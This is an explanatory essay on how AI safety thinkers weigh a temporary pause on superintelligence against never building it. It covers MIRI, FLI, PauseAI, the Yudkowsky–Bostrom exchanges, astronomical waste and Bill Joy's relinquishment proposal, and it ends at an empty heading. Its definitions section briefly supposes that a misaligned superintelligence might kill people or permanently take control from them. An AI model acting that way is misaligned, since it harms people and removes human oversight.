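# Pausing Superintelligence or Giving It Up: How AI Safety Thinking Treats the Choice

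## What separates a pause from giving superintelligence up?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Many leading AI companies say they want to build it within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a prohibition published in October 2025 and signed more than 71,000 times. Scientists, politicians and campaigners have called for a halt since 2023. Most describe it as a delay until someone can build superintelligence safely, and many add that never building it would be a loss. Others want it never built. Both groups talk of pauses and bans, so the word a speaker uses doesn't reliably show which group they belong to.

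### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect AGI to come first. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They worry about AGI partly because systems able to automate AI research might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years, so they would stop development before that point. Some in the industry think AGI may already be here. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*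 (2026).

Campaigners and legislators do not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Stop AI, a protest group, uses "AGI" for any smarter-than-human system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026, and their summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks. A ban on "superintelligence" can therefore cover systems that other people would call AGI.

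Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Engineers create a modern AI system's behaviour through automated training rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can predict with any certainty how the resulting system would act in situations unlike its training, or edit the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people or permanently take control from them, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task.

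An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Humanity could therefore survive and still suffer one, if its own choices permanently ruled out nearly everything it could have become.

Two older terms come from a dispute over human enhancement in the 2000s. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other human limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is transhumanism*, calls human nature "a work-in-progress, a half-baked beginning", and includes creating superintelligent machines among transhumanist themes. Bioconservatism is the view that using technology to alter human nature threatens something valuable and that society should restrict it. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) places the bioethicist Leon Kass, the political theorist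 Francis Fukuyama and the environmental writer Bill McKibben in this camp, and identifies the fear that enhancement will undermine human dignity as one of its central ideas. Bostrom was writing as an opponent of bioconservatism, but his description identifies an unusual kind of objection, which cannot be answered by showing that a technology works well.

### What would end the halt?

A halt can end on a date, on a condition, or not at all. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for six months without training any model larger than GPT-4 (*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023). Its 2025 Statement instead asks for a halt until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. PauseAI (2024), a largely volunteer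 campaign group, also wants a halt to last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

Some proposed halts have no set end. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, carries a draft treaty that would be "of unlimited duration" (Article XV). The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and review procedures in place. It would also ban superintelligence, and the bill's summary gives no condition for lifting that ban.

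In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares the practical drawbacks of ending a halt on a set date, ending it when a condition is met, and including no ending clause. A date is easy to verify, but the danger will not necessarily have passed by then, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can use the wait to prepare to speed up. A condition, such as the approval of an expert council, can follow the danger more closely, but governments may disagree with the experts about which risks matter, and companies with money at stake would work to meet the condition regardless of its purpose. Having no ending clause avoids arguments about whether it is time to end the halt, but the halt may outlast the danger. Finke would combine the approaches by starting with a fixed period, after which a new international organisation would specify the conditions for going further,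 with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

Treaties often don't specify what would count as success. Finke examined a group of arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all consent. So the absence of an ending clause in a proposed AI treaty is weak evidence that its drafters want it to last forever.

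### Would a world without superintelligence have lost something?

People who disagree sharply about a halt can agree that never building superintelligence would be a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares want development stopped, but in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they say they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Bostrom, who is far more wary of delay, reversed the title of their book in a 2026 paper, writing "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). He reasons that superintelligence could save and extend lives that will otherwise end. On the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) went further in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, calling never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

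In an exchange under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Deconfusing Pauses: Long Term Moratorium vs Slowing AI*, two people who favoured some kind of moratorium disagreed about how long it should last. One thought a halt of years or decades could be very valuable, "but only if we eventually lift it". This commenter argued that keeping it forever would require either an end to general scientific progress or constant surveillance of all people and computers, and regarded both as existential catastrophes. The other wanted a halt to last well beyond decades if feasible, and replied that a world with much slower progress might still flourish and might in time reach much of the same technology without superintelligence. To this person, valuing access to every region of science and technology for its own sake looked like treating progress as an end in itself.

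Believing that giving up superintelligence would be a loss does not determine which policy a person supports, and neither does believing the opposite. Someone who thinks a world without superintelligence would be poorer may still support a permanent ban because they think the danger outweighs the loss, while someone who sees no loss may settle for a short pause because they can't get a longer one.

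### The test question

One question separates these views better than the words "pause" and "ban" do: "If it were shown to be safe, should it be built?"

With the danger assumed away, the question shows whether a person has any other objection to superintelligence. Someone who fears that a system will escape control or pursue the wrong goals can answer yes. Others answer no because they think even a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers intended would displace human beings from a position they ought to keep, or change them into something they ought not to become.

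"Safe" here means only that the system does what people intend and does not kill or disempower them. Many supporters of a halt ask for more. PauseAI would permit even controllable AI only under strong democratic control, and the 2025 Statement requires public support. These supporters are still answering yes, on conditions that the world could in principle meet. Answering yes also doesn't commit anyone to a timetable, so a person can do so and be content to wait a century.

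Stop AI is a harder case. The group argues that nobody should build AGI because no experiment could ever show that it will stay safe forever. This argument permits a yes to the test question, since it would no longer hold if someone found a way to show that. But the same proposal also contains the belief that human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence, which points to a no because no proof of safety would change it.

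| Position | What would end the halt | "If it were shown to be safe, should it be built?" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | A date | Left open | The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 |
| Conditional prohibition | Stated conditions | Usually yes, once any other conditions hold | The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement |
| Indefinite halt | No date, though supporters may expect an end | Often yes | The draft treaty with unlimited duration in *Article XV* |
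| Permanent ban for reasons of safety | Nothing | Yes in principle, but nobody could show it | Stop AI's argument from the impossibility of proof |
| Refusal on principle | Nothing | No | The bioconservative objection to enhancement, if someone extends it to machines |

### Where the wording misleads

The people behind the draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website want superintelligence eventually, although the treaty reads like a decision to give it up. *Article I* bars every party from developing superintelligence "by any means", and Article XV sets no time limit. MIRI's researchers published an agreement with much the same structure in November 2025. They put the word "premature" in its title and said they meant it to last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists research into "the safe design of superhuman minds" among the things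 the agreement would allow time for. According to a note to *Article XV*, treaties of unlimited duration do end in practice. The 1947 trade agreement known as GATT was replaced in 1994, and the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

"Pause" can mislead in the opposite direction. Sanders calls for an immediate pause on advanced AI and, in the same sentence, for a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the senator does not want superintelligence development to resume. PauseAI and Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, accept never developing superintelligence as a possible outcome but do not start from it. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Elmore said a pause would give people time to work out how to control AI, but also that "we may discover that it's just never going to be safe", in which case the effort might go into never developing superintelligence.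 In *Pause World*, she lists whether AI must stay "below a certain line forever" among the open questions. Under PauseAI's written proposal, nobody should ever train such systems if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. But PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* also treats a pause that lasts too long as a danger, because humanity would miss the benefits of AI and might face other existential risks without its help.

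Some writers do not separate the two options. The essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* asks for room to discuss a single proposal, to not build AGI "right now, or maybe ever". Reporters and critics also change the terms when they repeat them. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described the 2025 Statement as a call for a ban on research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said publicly that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as quoted in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Statement's text also supports a stricter reading than Russell's. It says that no one should lift the prohibition before its two conditions hold, so a person who hopes it is never lifted could consistently sign. A year later, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a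 pause at a *New York Times* DealBook panel, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had served in the Trump White House, objected more to the Statement's condition about proving safety than he would have to a permanent ban. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the text had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he could not see how existing research could proceed under the condition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. He agreed with another signatory, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that most people would see the condition as a concession.

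## Why did early AI safety thinkers count never building it as a loss?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky now disagree about how long humanity should wait for superintelligence, and they were already arguing about it in the 1990s as members of the same email list. The Extropy Institute in California ran the list for people who expected technology to transform human life. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, describes their philosophy, extropianism, as a libertarian strain of transhumanism. Extropians hoped to eliminate disease and even death, possibly by moving minds into computers, and they pictured humanity settling the universe. They expected superintelligence to bring all this about, so they wanted somebody to build it.

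Early AI safety thinkers took the idea of a sudden break in history from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He used the word "singularity" for the point when greater-than-human intelligence appears and people can no longer foresee what follows. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the technical means to create such intelligence within thirty years, wrote that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards, and asked whether anyone could prevent it. In September 1998 he joined the extropians' list to discuss the idea with members including Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), who had been debating whether a human could understand a posthuman at all.

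Some members of the list saw little to fear. In March 1999, Billy Brown wrote that the singularity was unlikely to be bad for humans, and that he could not imagine such a powerful being caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) replied to the list, asking why not.

### Yudkowsky's case for speed

Yudkowsky grew up believing that people who wanted to restrain technology were usually wrong. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) he recalls his father saying that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to the environmental pessimists of the 1960s and 1970s. After that he pictured scientists and engineers on one side, and on the other the kind of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth.

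Yudkowsky's first formal argument for building superintelligence relied on the possibility that life has meaning, not on a list of benefits. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) reconstructs the argument eleven years after he first made it. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so nobody has a reason to hold back. If life does have meaning, humans have argued about what it is for 2,500 years without settling the matter, so they need something smarter to settle it for them. He concluded that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. If someone warned that the machine might wipe out humanity, he could reply that either wiping out humanity was right, or nothing was right and the warning had no force.

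The argument has a gap, because Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind able to work out what was right would necessarily do it. He writes that he did not notice he was assuming this.

A second reason for speed came from molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building machines and materials atom by atom. In 1997 or 1998, other technology enthusiasts told him that defending against hostile nanotechnology would be easy. He thought this was foolish because attackers had held the advantage over defenders since the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and the dispute made him realize for the first time that humanity might not survive. He concluded that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, which meant continuing with what he had already planned. Looking back in 2008, he considered it a failure that the realization had not made him rethink his plans for AI.

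Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, turned these views into a creed. A "Singularitarian", by his definition, was someone who believed that creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and who worked to bring it about. The word already existed. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus had coined it, and Yudkowsky gave it this more specific meaning. He wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the singularity "as fast as possible", and he gave several reasons against waiting:

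- Sooner or later somebody would build either a superweapon or a superintelligence. People could choose only which came first, and an intelligence might at least have a conscience.
- Delay would leave the choice unchanged and condemn many people now living to die of old age. Yudkowsky put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, and wanted his own four grandparents, all still alive, to reach the singularity.
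- Holding the technology back would take coercion, and coercion would push development into secret, probably into the hands of rogue states or terrorists.

He applied the same rule to nanotechnology, even though he expected it to cause a short global war. He opposed banning it, partly because he thought a campaign against one technology would make it easier to regulate others, including AI. He also feared that enthusiasts for different technologies would try to stop each other's and spend their time on sabotage.

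In one passage, Yudkowsky's reasoning goes beyond concern for human lives. He considered what would follow if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them. He wrote that all of humanity might still share the goal of building it, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war. He called this much less attractive than a future in which people lived on and grew without limit, but the passage shows how much he valued greater intelligence for itself. On that view, a world that never built superintelligence would lose something even if everyone in it were content.

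### The argument with Bostrom

Bostrom joined the list in 1996, while he was a graduate student at the London School of Economics. He wanted superintelligence too, but he doubted that sooner was always better. On 4 December 1998, in a message titled "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?", he told Yudkowsky that if postponing the singularity by one year would dramatically raise the chance that everyone then alive survived it, waiting was "the morally right thing to do" (Bostrom 1998). Creating superintelligent posthumans would be good, he wrote, but it would also be good if the people reading the list got to become such beings.

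Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he did not care, morally, when the singularity happened, provided it came within the next thousand years or so. The universe was already fifteen billion years old, he argued, and "the tradeoff between time and probability is all in favor of probability". He was in a hurry only because he thought humanity became more likely to destroy itself the longer it waited. He had no objection in principle to Bostrom's one-year delay if it raised the overall chance of reaching the singularity, but he thought delay was far more likely to make things worse.

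The two agreed that a small gain in the chance of success was worth a long delay, but they disagreed about whether waiting was more dangerous than building and about what a superintelligence would want.

Most AI safety researchers now share the view Bostrom held at the time about what a superintelligence would want. He wrote that some very intelligent humans were also very wicked, and that a mind could recognise what was good without being moved to do it. He concluded that developers should build strong moral drives into a superintelligence, along with a high value on human survival, and take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted this two days later and called it "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that people would define "human" badly and that the machine would enforce their definition forever. He imagined people kept alive for trillions of years, forbidden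 to change themselves and unable to escape their boredom. He wanted a machine that looked for correct moral answers, rather than one given its makers' guesses. Writing to another member of the list on 8 December, Bostrom (1998) said the trick was to choose a superintelligence's values so wisely that it would not want to hurt anyone, so nobody would need to restrain it.

Yudkowsky still feared a badly specified goal after the exchange, and that fear remains part of the case that alignment is hard. But he gradually gave up the belief that a clever enough machine would arrive at morality on its own. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its mission was still to create a self-improving AI, but now a "Friendly" one. In the April 2001 revision of his *Principles*,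 he conceded that the idea of Friendly AI had made matters more complicated. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back in late 2002 on his 1997 AI proposals, which he calls folly in the title.

The Singularity Institute later became MIRI, which now campaigns for the halt that its founder, Yudkowsky, once argued against. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Yudkowsky spent several years as an accelerationist "before recognizing that AI alignment didn't come free", and that both of them still dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures". Yudkowsky still wanted the same future after he changed his forecast of what haste would produce, so he naturally sees a halt as a way of getting there later.

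Bostrom took a more academic route. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) dates to 1998 and Khatchadourian describes as less libertarian than the Extropy Institute. In 2005 Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he hired the extropians Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler. Its early research was mostly about the ethics of human enhancement, but it also covered the gravest dangers facing humanity. Bostrom saw the two subjects as connected. As early as 2001, according to Ough, he was writing that nanotechnology and machine intelligence could interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future.

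### "Never" as a catastrophe by definition

A risk can be existential without killing anyone. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a 2023 interview with Florence Read of UnHerd, Bostrom gave a global surveillance dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow as an example of curtailed potential. Even a terrible collapse of civilisation would not necessarily qualify, because another civilisation might rise hundreds or thousands of years later.

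In a 2013 paper in the journal *Global Policy*, Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four kinds. In one, which he called permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, by which he meant something close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature physically achievable. A civilisation could stagnate by collapsing and never recovering, or by levelling off permanently. Khatchadourian found the same division in Bostrom's picture of the future, which had three possible outcomes: posthuman life spreading through the universe, extinction or irreparable disaster, and, between these, people living much as they do now, stuck forever in the "human era".

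Toby Ord, a philosopher Bostrom hired early on, used a similar definition of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020). He allowed that people might bring one about willingly. One of his examples was a world that completely renounces further technological progress. He said natural hazards would eventually destroy such a world.

To get from these definitions to the conclusion that never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe takes a short chain of premises:

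1. An outcome can be an existential catastrophe although everyone survives it, if it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.
2. Humanity's potential is the best future it could reach, however far that lies above anything it has known.
3. Without superintelligence, humanity would fall far short of that future.
4. A world that never builds superintelligence stays without it permanently.

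The conclusion follows if all four hold. "Never" implies permanence, but how broadly to use "catastrophe" is a choice. Suppose that people lived for a hundred million years in peace and good health, with roughly today's machines, and were glad of their lives. Under the broad definition, if they could have had something vastly better, they would have suffered an existential catastrophe without noticing. Someone who finds this absurd will probably want to measure the future against what people need or have reason to want, rather than against the most that physics allows. That person can accept everything Bostrom says about the possible benefits of superintelligence and still deny that going without them is a catastrophe.

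The claim that humanity would fall far short without superintelligence is about the world, and it is the hardest of the four to establish. Establishing it requires an account of how large the best future is and how quickly humanity has to reach it, which Bostrom had offered in 2003.

### What a delay costs

*Astronomical Waste*, a short paper by Bostrom in the journal *Utilitas*, begins by pointing out that stars are giving off energy that warms nothing and could be supporting people. Bostrom tried to estimate how many lives humanity forgoes for each second it delays settling the local supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

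The cautious version of the estimate assumes ordinary biological humans. If each of the 10¹³ stars in the supercluster could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at any one time. Allowing for the length of a human life, Bostrom put the loss at about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) potential lives for every second of delay.

The larger version assumes that computers could run human minds. Bostrom used estimates that a star's energy could power 10⁴² computing operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, each second of delay loses roughly 10²⁹ potential lives.

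Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though they seem to favour enormous haste. He compared the loss from arriving late with the loss from never arriving. Suppose the resources remain usable for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would then lose about 1% of everything the future could have held. Raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point loses as much on average, because it removes the whole future in one case out of a hundred. A person who wants to maximise the expected number of good lives should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to make extinction one percentage point less likely. Bostrom thought galaxies would last for billions of years, so the acceptable delay would, if anything, be longer.

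The delays that anyone now proposes for AI are tiny on this scale. A century is one ten-millionth of a billion years, so waiting that long would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just over one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. A long delay therefore loses almost nothing, while a permanent one loses everything. This calculation quantifies what Yudkowsky had told Bostrom about time and probability five years earlier.

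But this calculation counts only the resources wasted during a delay and assumes that humanity survives it. If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, the risk over a century is about 9.5%, nearly a million times the loss from wasted starlight. A hundred-year halt that cut the danger from AI from 20% to 10% would then leave humanity's overall chance of survival roughly unchanged. Yudkowsky's hurry in 1998 came from this risk of waiting. Bostrom's figures show that the wasted resources hardly matter, but they don't refute that concern. Whether a delay is wise depends on how dangerous the wait would be compared with how much safer it would make the eventual attempt.

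### Does the best future need superintelligence?

The figures in *Astronomical Waste* concern delays in settling space. Superintelligence enters the calculation only as a way of getting there, which is a problem for the premise that humanity would fall far short without it. If ten million years of delay forfeits only 1% of the future, a slower route to the same destination also sacrifices very little. Unaided human scientists might need ten thousand years to develop technology that a superintelligence could design in ten, but by Bostrom's reckoning, that delay would forfeit only about a thousandth of one percent of the future. Never building superintelligence is therefore ruinous only if people could not reach most of that future without it, however long they had.

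Bostrom does hold the stronger view. He told Read that "all the paths to really great futures ultimately lead through" machine superintelligence, though in the interview he did not argue for the "all". Ord's example does little to support this view. A civilisation that renounced all further technology might well be defenceless against an asteroid or a supervolcano, but one that renounced a single technology could keep improving its telescopes and rockets. How much of the hoped-for future this second civilisation could still reach depends on particular cases, such as whether human researchers could cure ageing by themselves.

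In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky ruled out a good future without superintelligence for a different reason. He thought no intelligent species could stay at the same level of intelligence forever. Within a thousand years somebody would enhance a brain or build an AI despite any safeguards, and within a million years even natural selection would produce something superintelligent. If he was right, a world could still lack superintelligence a million years from now only if its people had died out or some power had held them back by force.

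People who call never building superintelligence a catastrophe often seem to be imagining the surveillance state that would have to enforce the ban, or a collapse that would make the choice irrelevant. Bostrom lists both among his examples of existential danger. People who think never building it would be tolerable tend to imagine a free society that could build superintelligence and has decided not to. If such a society can last, then much of the horror comes from the means of enforcement. The rest of the loss is whatever only a superintelligence could have provided, and nobody knows how much that is worth.

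### Counting people who may never live

Almost all the lives in Bostrom's estimates belong to people who do not exist and may never exist. Counting the absence of those lives as a loss means taking an impersonal view, on which a future is better for containing more good lives, whoever lives them. A person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist, or who will exist regardless of the choice. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the best-known statement of the person-affecting view in 1973, writing that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, if nobody ever settles the Virgo supercluster, the people who would have lived there are not deprived of anything, because they never exist.

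The usual reply comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large decisions affect who meets whom and when people have children, and therefore which people are born. Suppose a society uses up its resources and leaves its descendants two centuries later in misery. The policy did not make those descendants worse off, because if the society had been more careful, different people would have been born instead. As long as the descendants' lives are worth living, the policy has no victims on a strict person-affecting view. Most people still think the society did wrong. The case suggests that morality must give some weight to possible people, but it does not show that each of them counts as much as someone alive now.

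Parfit also showed a problem with counting everyone equally and aiming only for the largest total. For any population of very happy people, a much larger population with lives barely worth living could have more total happiness. Someone who only adds up welfare has to prefer the larger population, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* also relies on adding up welfare, though its argument doesn't depend on the lives being barely worth living.

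Placing enormous value on the future also creates problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Us Utopia or Dystopia?*, which summarises Khatchadourian's profile, reports Bostrom's argument that even the tiniest step towards reducing the chance of extinction is nearly infinitely valuable. If so, no sacrifice by living people is too large, provided it makes extinction very slightly less likely. Many readers take this as a sign that the method is flawed. Valuing the future this highly doesn't reliably favour caution, either. If never building superintelligence would lose almost all of the future's value, building it with a 5% chance of survival is better.

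Without the impersonal view, there is no sharp contrast between delaying superintelligence and never building it. For people alive today, a 150-year halt is nearly the same as a permanent ban, because neither would give them anything superintelligence might have offered. A short delay would deprive them of part of what a ban would. Bostrom noticed this in 2003. In a separate section on the person-affecting view, he found that it gave more weight to speed if people then living had a real chance of surviving to enjoy the results. His 2026 paper on timing starts from the interests of people already alive. The early view that a pause does little harm while a ban is a disaster therefore depends on a disputed theory about people who do not yet exist.

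### Bostrom's fear of "permafrost"

For most of his career Bostrom wrote as if the great danger were that people would build superintelligence carelessly. In late 2023, after a year in which governments had begun to take that danger seriously, he also started to worry that people might never build it. "It would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", he told Read. He feared that AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it, ending in a "permafrost" or a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier. He also said that people should still be slightly more concerned about AI than they were.

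Bostrom gave two reasons why an overreaction might be fatal. First, people might resolve to wait a thousand years, and civilisation was unlikely to stay on track for that long. At the 0.1% annual risk used above, it would have about a 37% chance of doing so. Second, the total risk depends on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, then nanotechnology, then superintelligence, humanity has to survive all three. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, Bostrom expected it to deal with the other two. If each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a successful superintelligence removes the other dangers completely, the total risk is about 27% in the first order and 10% in the second. Bostrom added that the problem was more complicated than this, because people also need time to prepare for AI. Yudkowsky had used the same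 reasoning about nanotechnology in the 1990s to argue for developing superintelligence at full speed.

Some opponents of AI regulation treated the interview as a recantation. One widely shared post announced that Bostrom regretted his focus on AI risk. He had said so, on the grounds that others had now taken up the warning. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) went through the transcript in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* and found that only the expression of regret was unusual. He wrote that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI regularly affirmed that never building AGI would be tragic, and that he could not think of anyone in that circle who explicitly denied it.

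In a June 2022 statement that he later reposted, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said MIRI's leadership thought that never building AGI "would be the worst catastrophe in history" and would lose nearly all of the future's value. Bensinger agreed with Bostrom that society might overreact, but thought it was far more likely to do too little. He thought that if the world avoided the worst outcomes, taking much too long to build AGI was one of the more realistic ways for things to go moderately badly.

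Mowshowitz put the chance of humanity stopping AGI indefinitely above 1%, but below 10% even if AGI is not especially hard to build and civilisation holds together for a few decades. He doubted that fear could permanently lock in a society's choices in the way Bostrom imagined. He agreed that "never" would be tragic, but far less tragic than everyone dying. If he had to choose between never building AGI and building it now, he would accept a risk of extinction above 2% but far below 50% to build it.

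These answers imply very different estimates of what would be lost. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a future with a successful superintelligence is worth 1, Bensinger's statement suggests that a future without superintelligence is worth nearly 0. If so, building it at a 90% risk of extinction would be better than never building it. MIRI can still oppose building it now, because its leaders think people could build it later with much better odds. Mowshowitz's limits put the value of a future without superintelligence between well over a half and 0.98, unless he gives extra weight to the people whom extinction would kill. He could support a permanent ban if no better option were available. Someone with the view Bensinger described would find such a ban much harder to support, however dangerous the technology looked.

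## What did Bill Joy propose in 2000, and why was it rejected?

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that people should give up some of the new century's most promising technologies because they might end the human species. He called this relinquishment. That same year, Yudkowsky called for nearly the opposite, a singularity "as fast as possible".

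Joy traced his worry to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with machines and become nearly immortal. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and the passage that troubled Joy most described people who depend so heavily on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but felt he had to confront the argument.

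### Why these technologies seemed worse than the bomb

Joy's essay concerns genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called GNR. He thought they differed from nuclear weapons in who could use them. Building a bomb had required rare materials, closely guarded information and large facilities, so for a long time only states could build one. Joy expected GNR to require little besides knowledge, which anyone can copy.

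Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a microscopic robot could also copy itself, so one malicious person or one laboratory accident might start something that nobody could stop. Governments had developed nuclear weapons for war, but companies were developing GNR for profit, through a series of small steps that each looked sensible.

In genetics, Joy feared an artificial plague. In nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", tough artificial bacteria that could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days. In robotics, he feared that machines would displace humans. He cited Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which were displaced by mammals from the north within a few thousand years of North and South America joining. In Moravec's account, robots would outcompete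 humans, so this danger would remain even if only a few rich companies could build them.

Joy cited other people's estimates of the risk rather than making his own. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30% or more. Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of "making it through," though he admitted he was known as an optimist.

### What Joy wanted people to give up

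Joy proposed limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he never listed them. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, so he was not asking for an end to genetic engineering. He wrote that people might understand what to give up if they first agreed on what they wanted. Many of his critics attacked a broader ban than the essay spells out, but Joy had left them to guess where the limits would be.

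Joy modeled his proposal on the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions. As he explained it, the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country was safer without them. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, and one banning chemical weapons in 1993.

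Joy admitted that verification would be harder for GNR. Inspectors could detect the radioactivity from a nuclear test, and they could more or less separate military uses of nuclear technology from commercial ones. With GNR, the same laboratory might do both kinds of work. Joy proposed verification modeled on the biological weapons regime but on an unprecedented scale. This was a weak model, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. His inspections would cover computer networks as well as buildings, with new legal protection for the trade secrets that companies would have to reveal. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

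### Danger and human worth

Joy's case for relinquishment depends mainly on danger. He argued that if the unlimited pursuit of knowledge put everyone at risk of extinction, people should reconsider that pursuit, even though they had long valued it. But he also had objections that would apply even if the technologies were proven safe. He doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be themselves, or even human. And he feared that if people re-engineered themselves into separate and unequal species, they would undermine the equality that democracy depends on.

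Other passages concern how much people would lose by giving up a technology, rather than how dangerous it is. Joy quoted Thoreau's remark that a person is rich in proportion to the things he can afford to let alone. He took from the Dalai Lama the idea that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. He also borrowed the French writer Jacques Attali's contrast between four utopias, and preferred fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on other people's, to Kurzweil's technological eternity. These passages make the loss from relinquishment seem smaller, so that a smaller risk is enough to justify it.

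If someone had shown these technologies to be safe, Joy would probably have welcomed the medicines and still objected to machines that replaced people. The essay doesn't quite settle this, because he never considers his safety concerns separately from his other objections.

### Drexler's shields and Kurzweil's narrower limits

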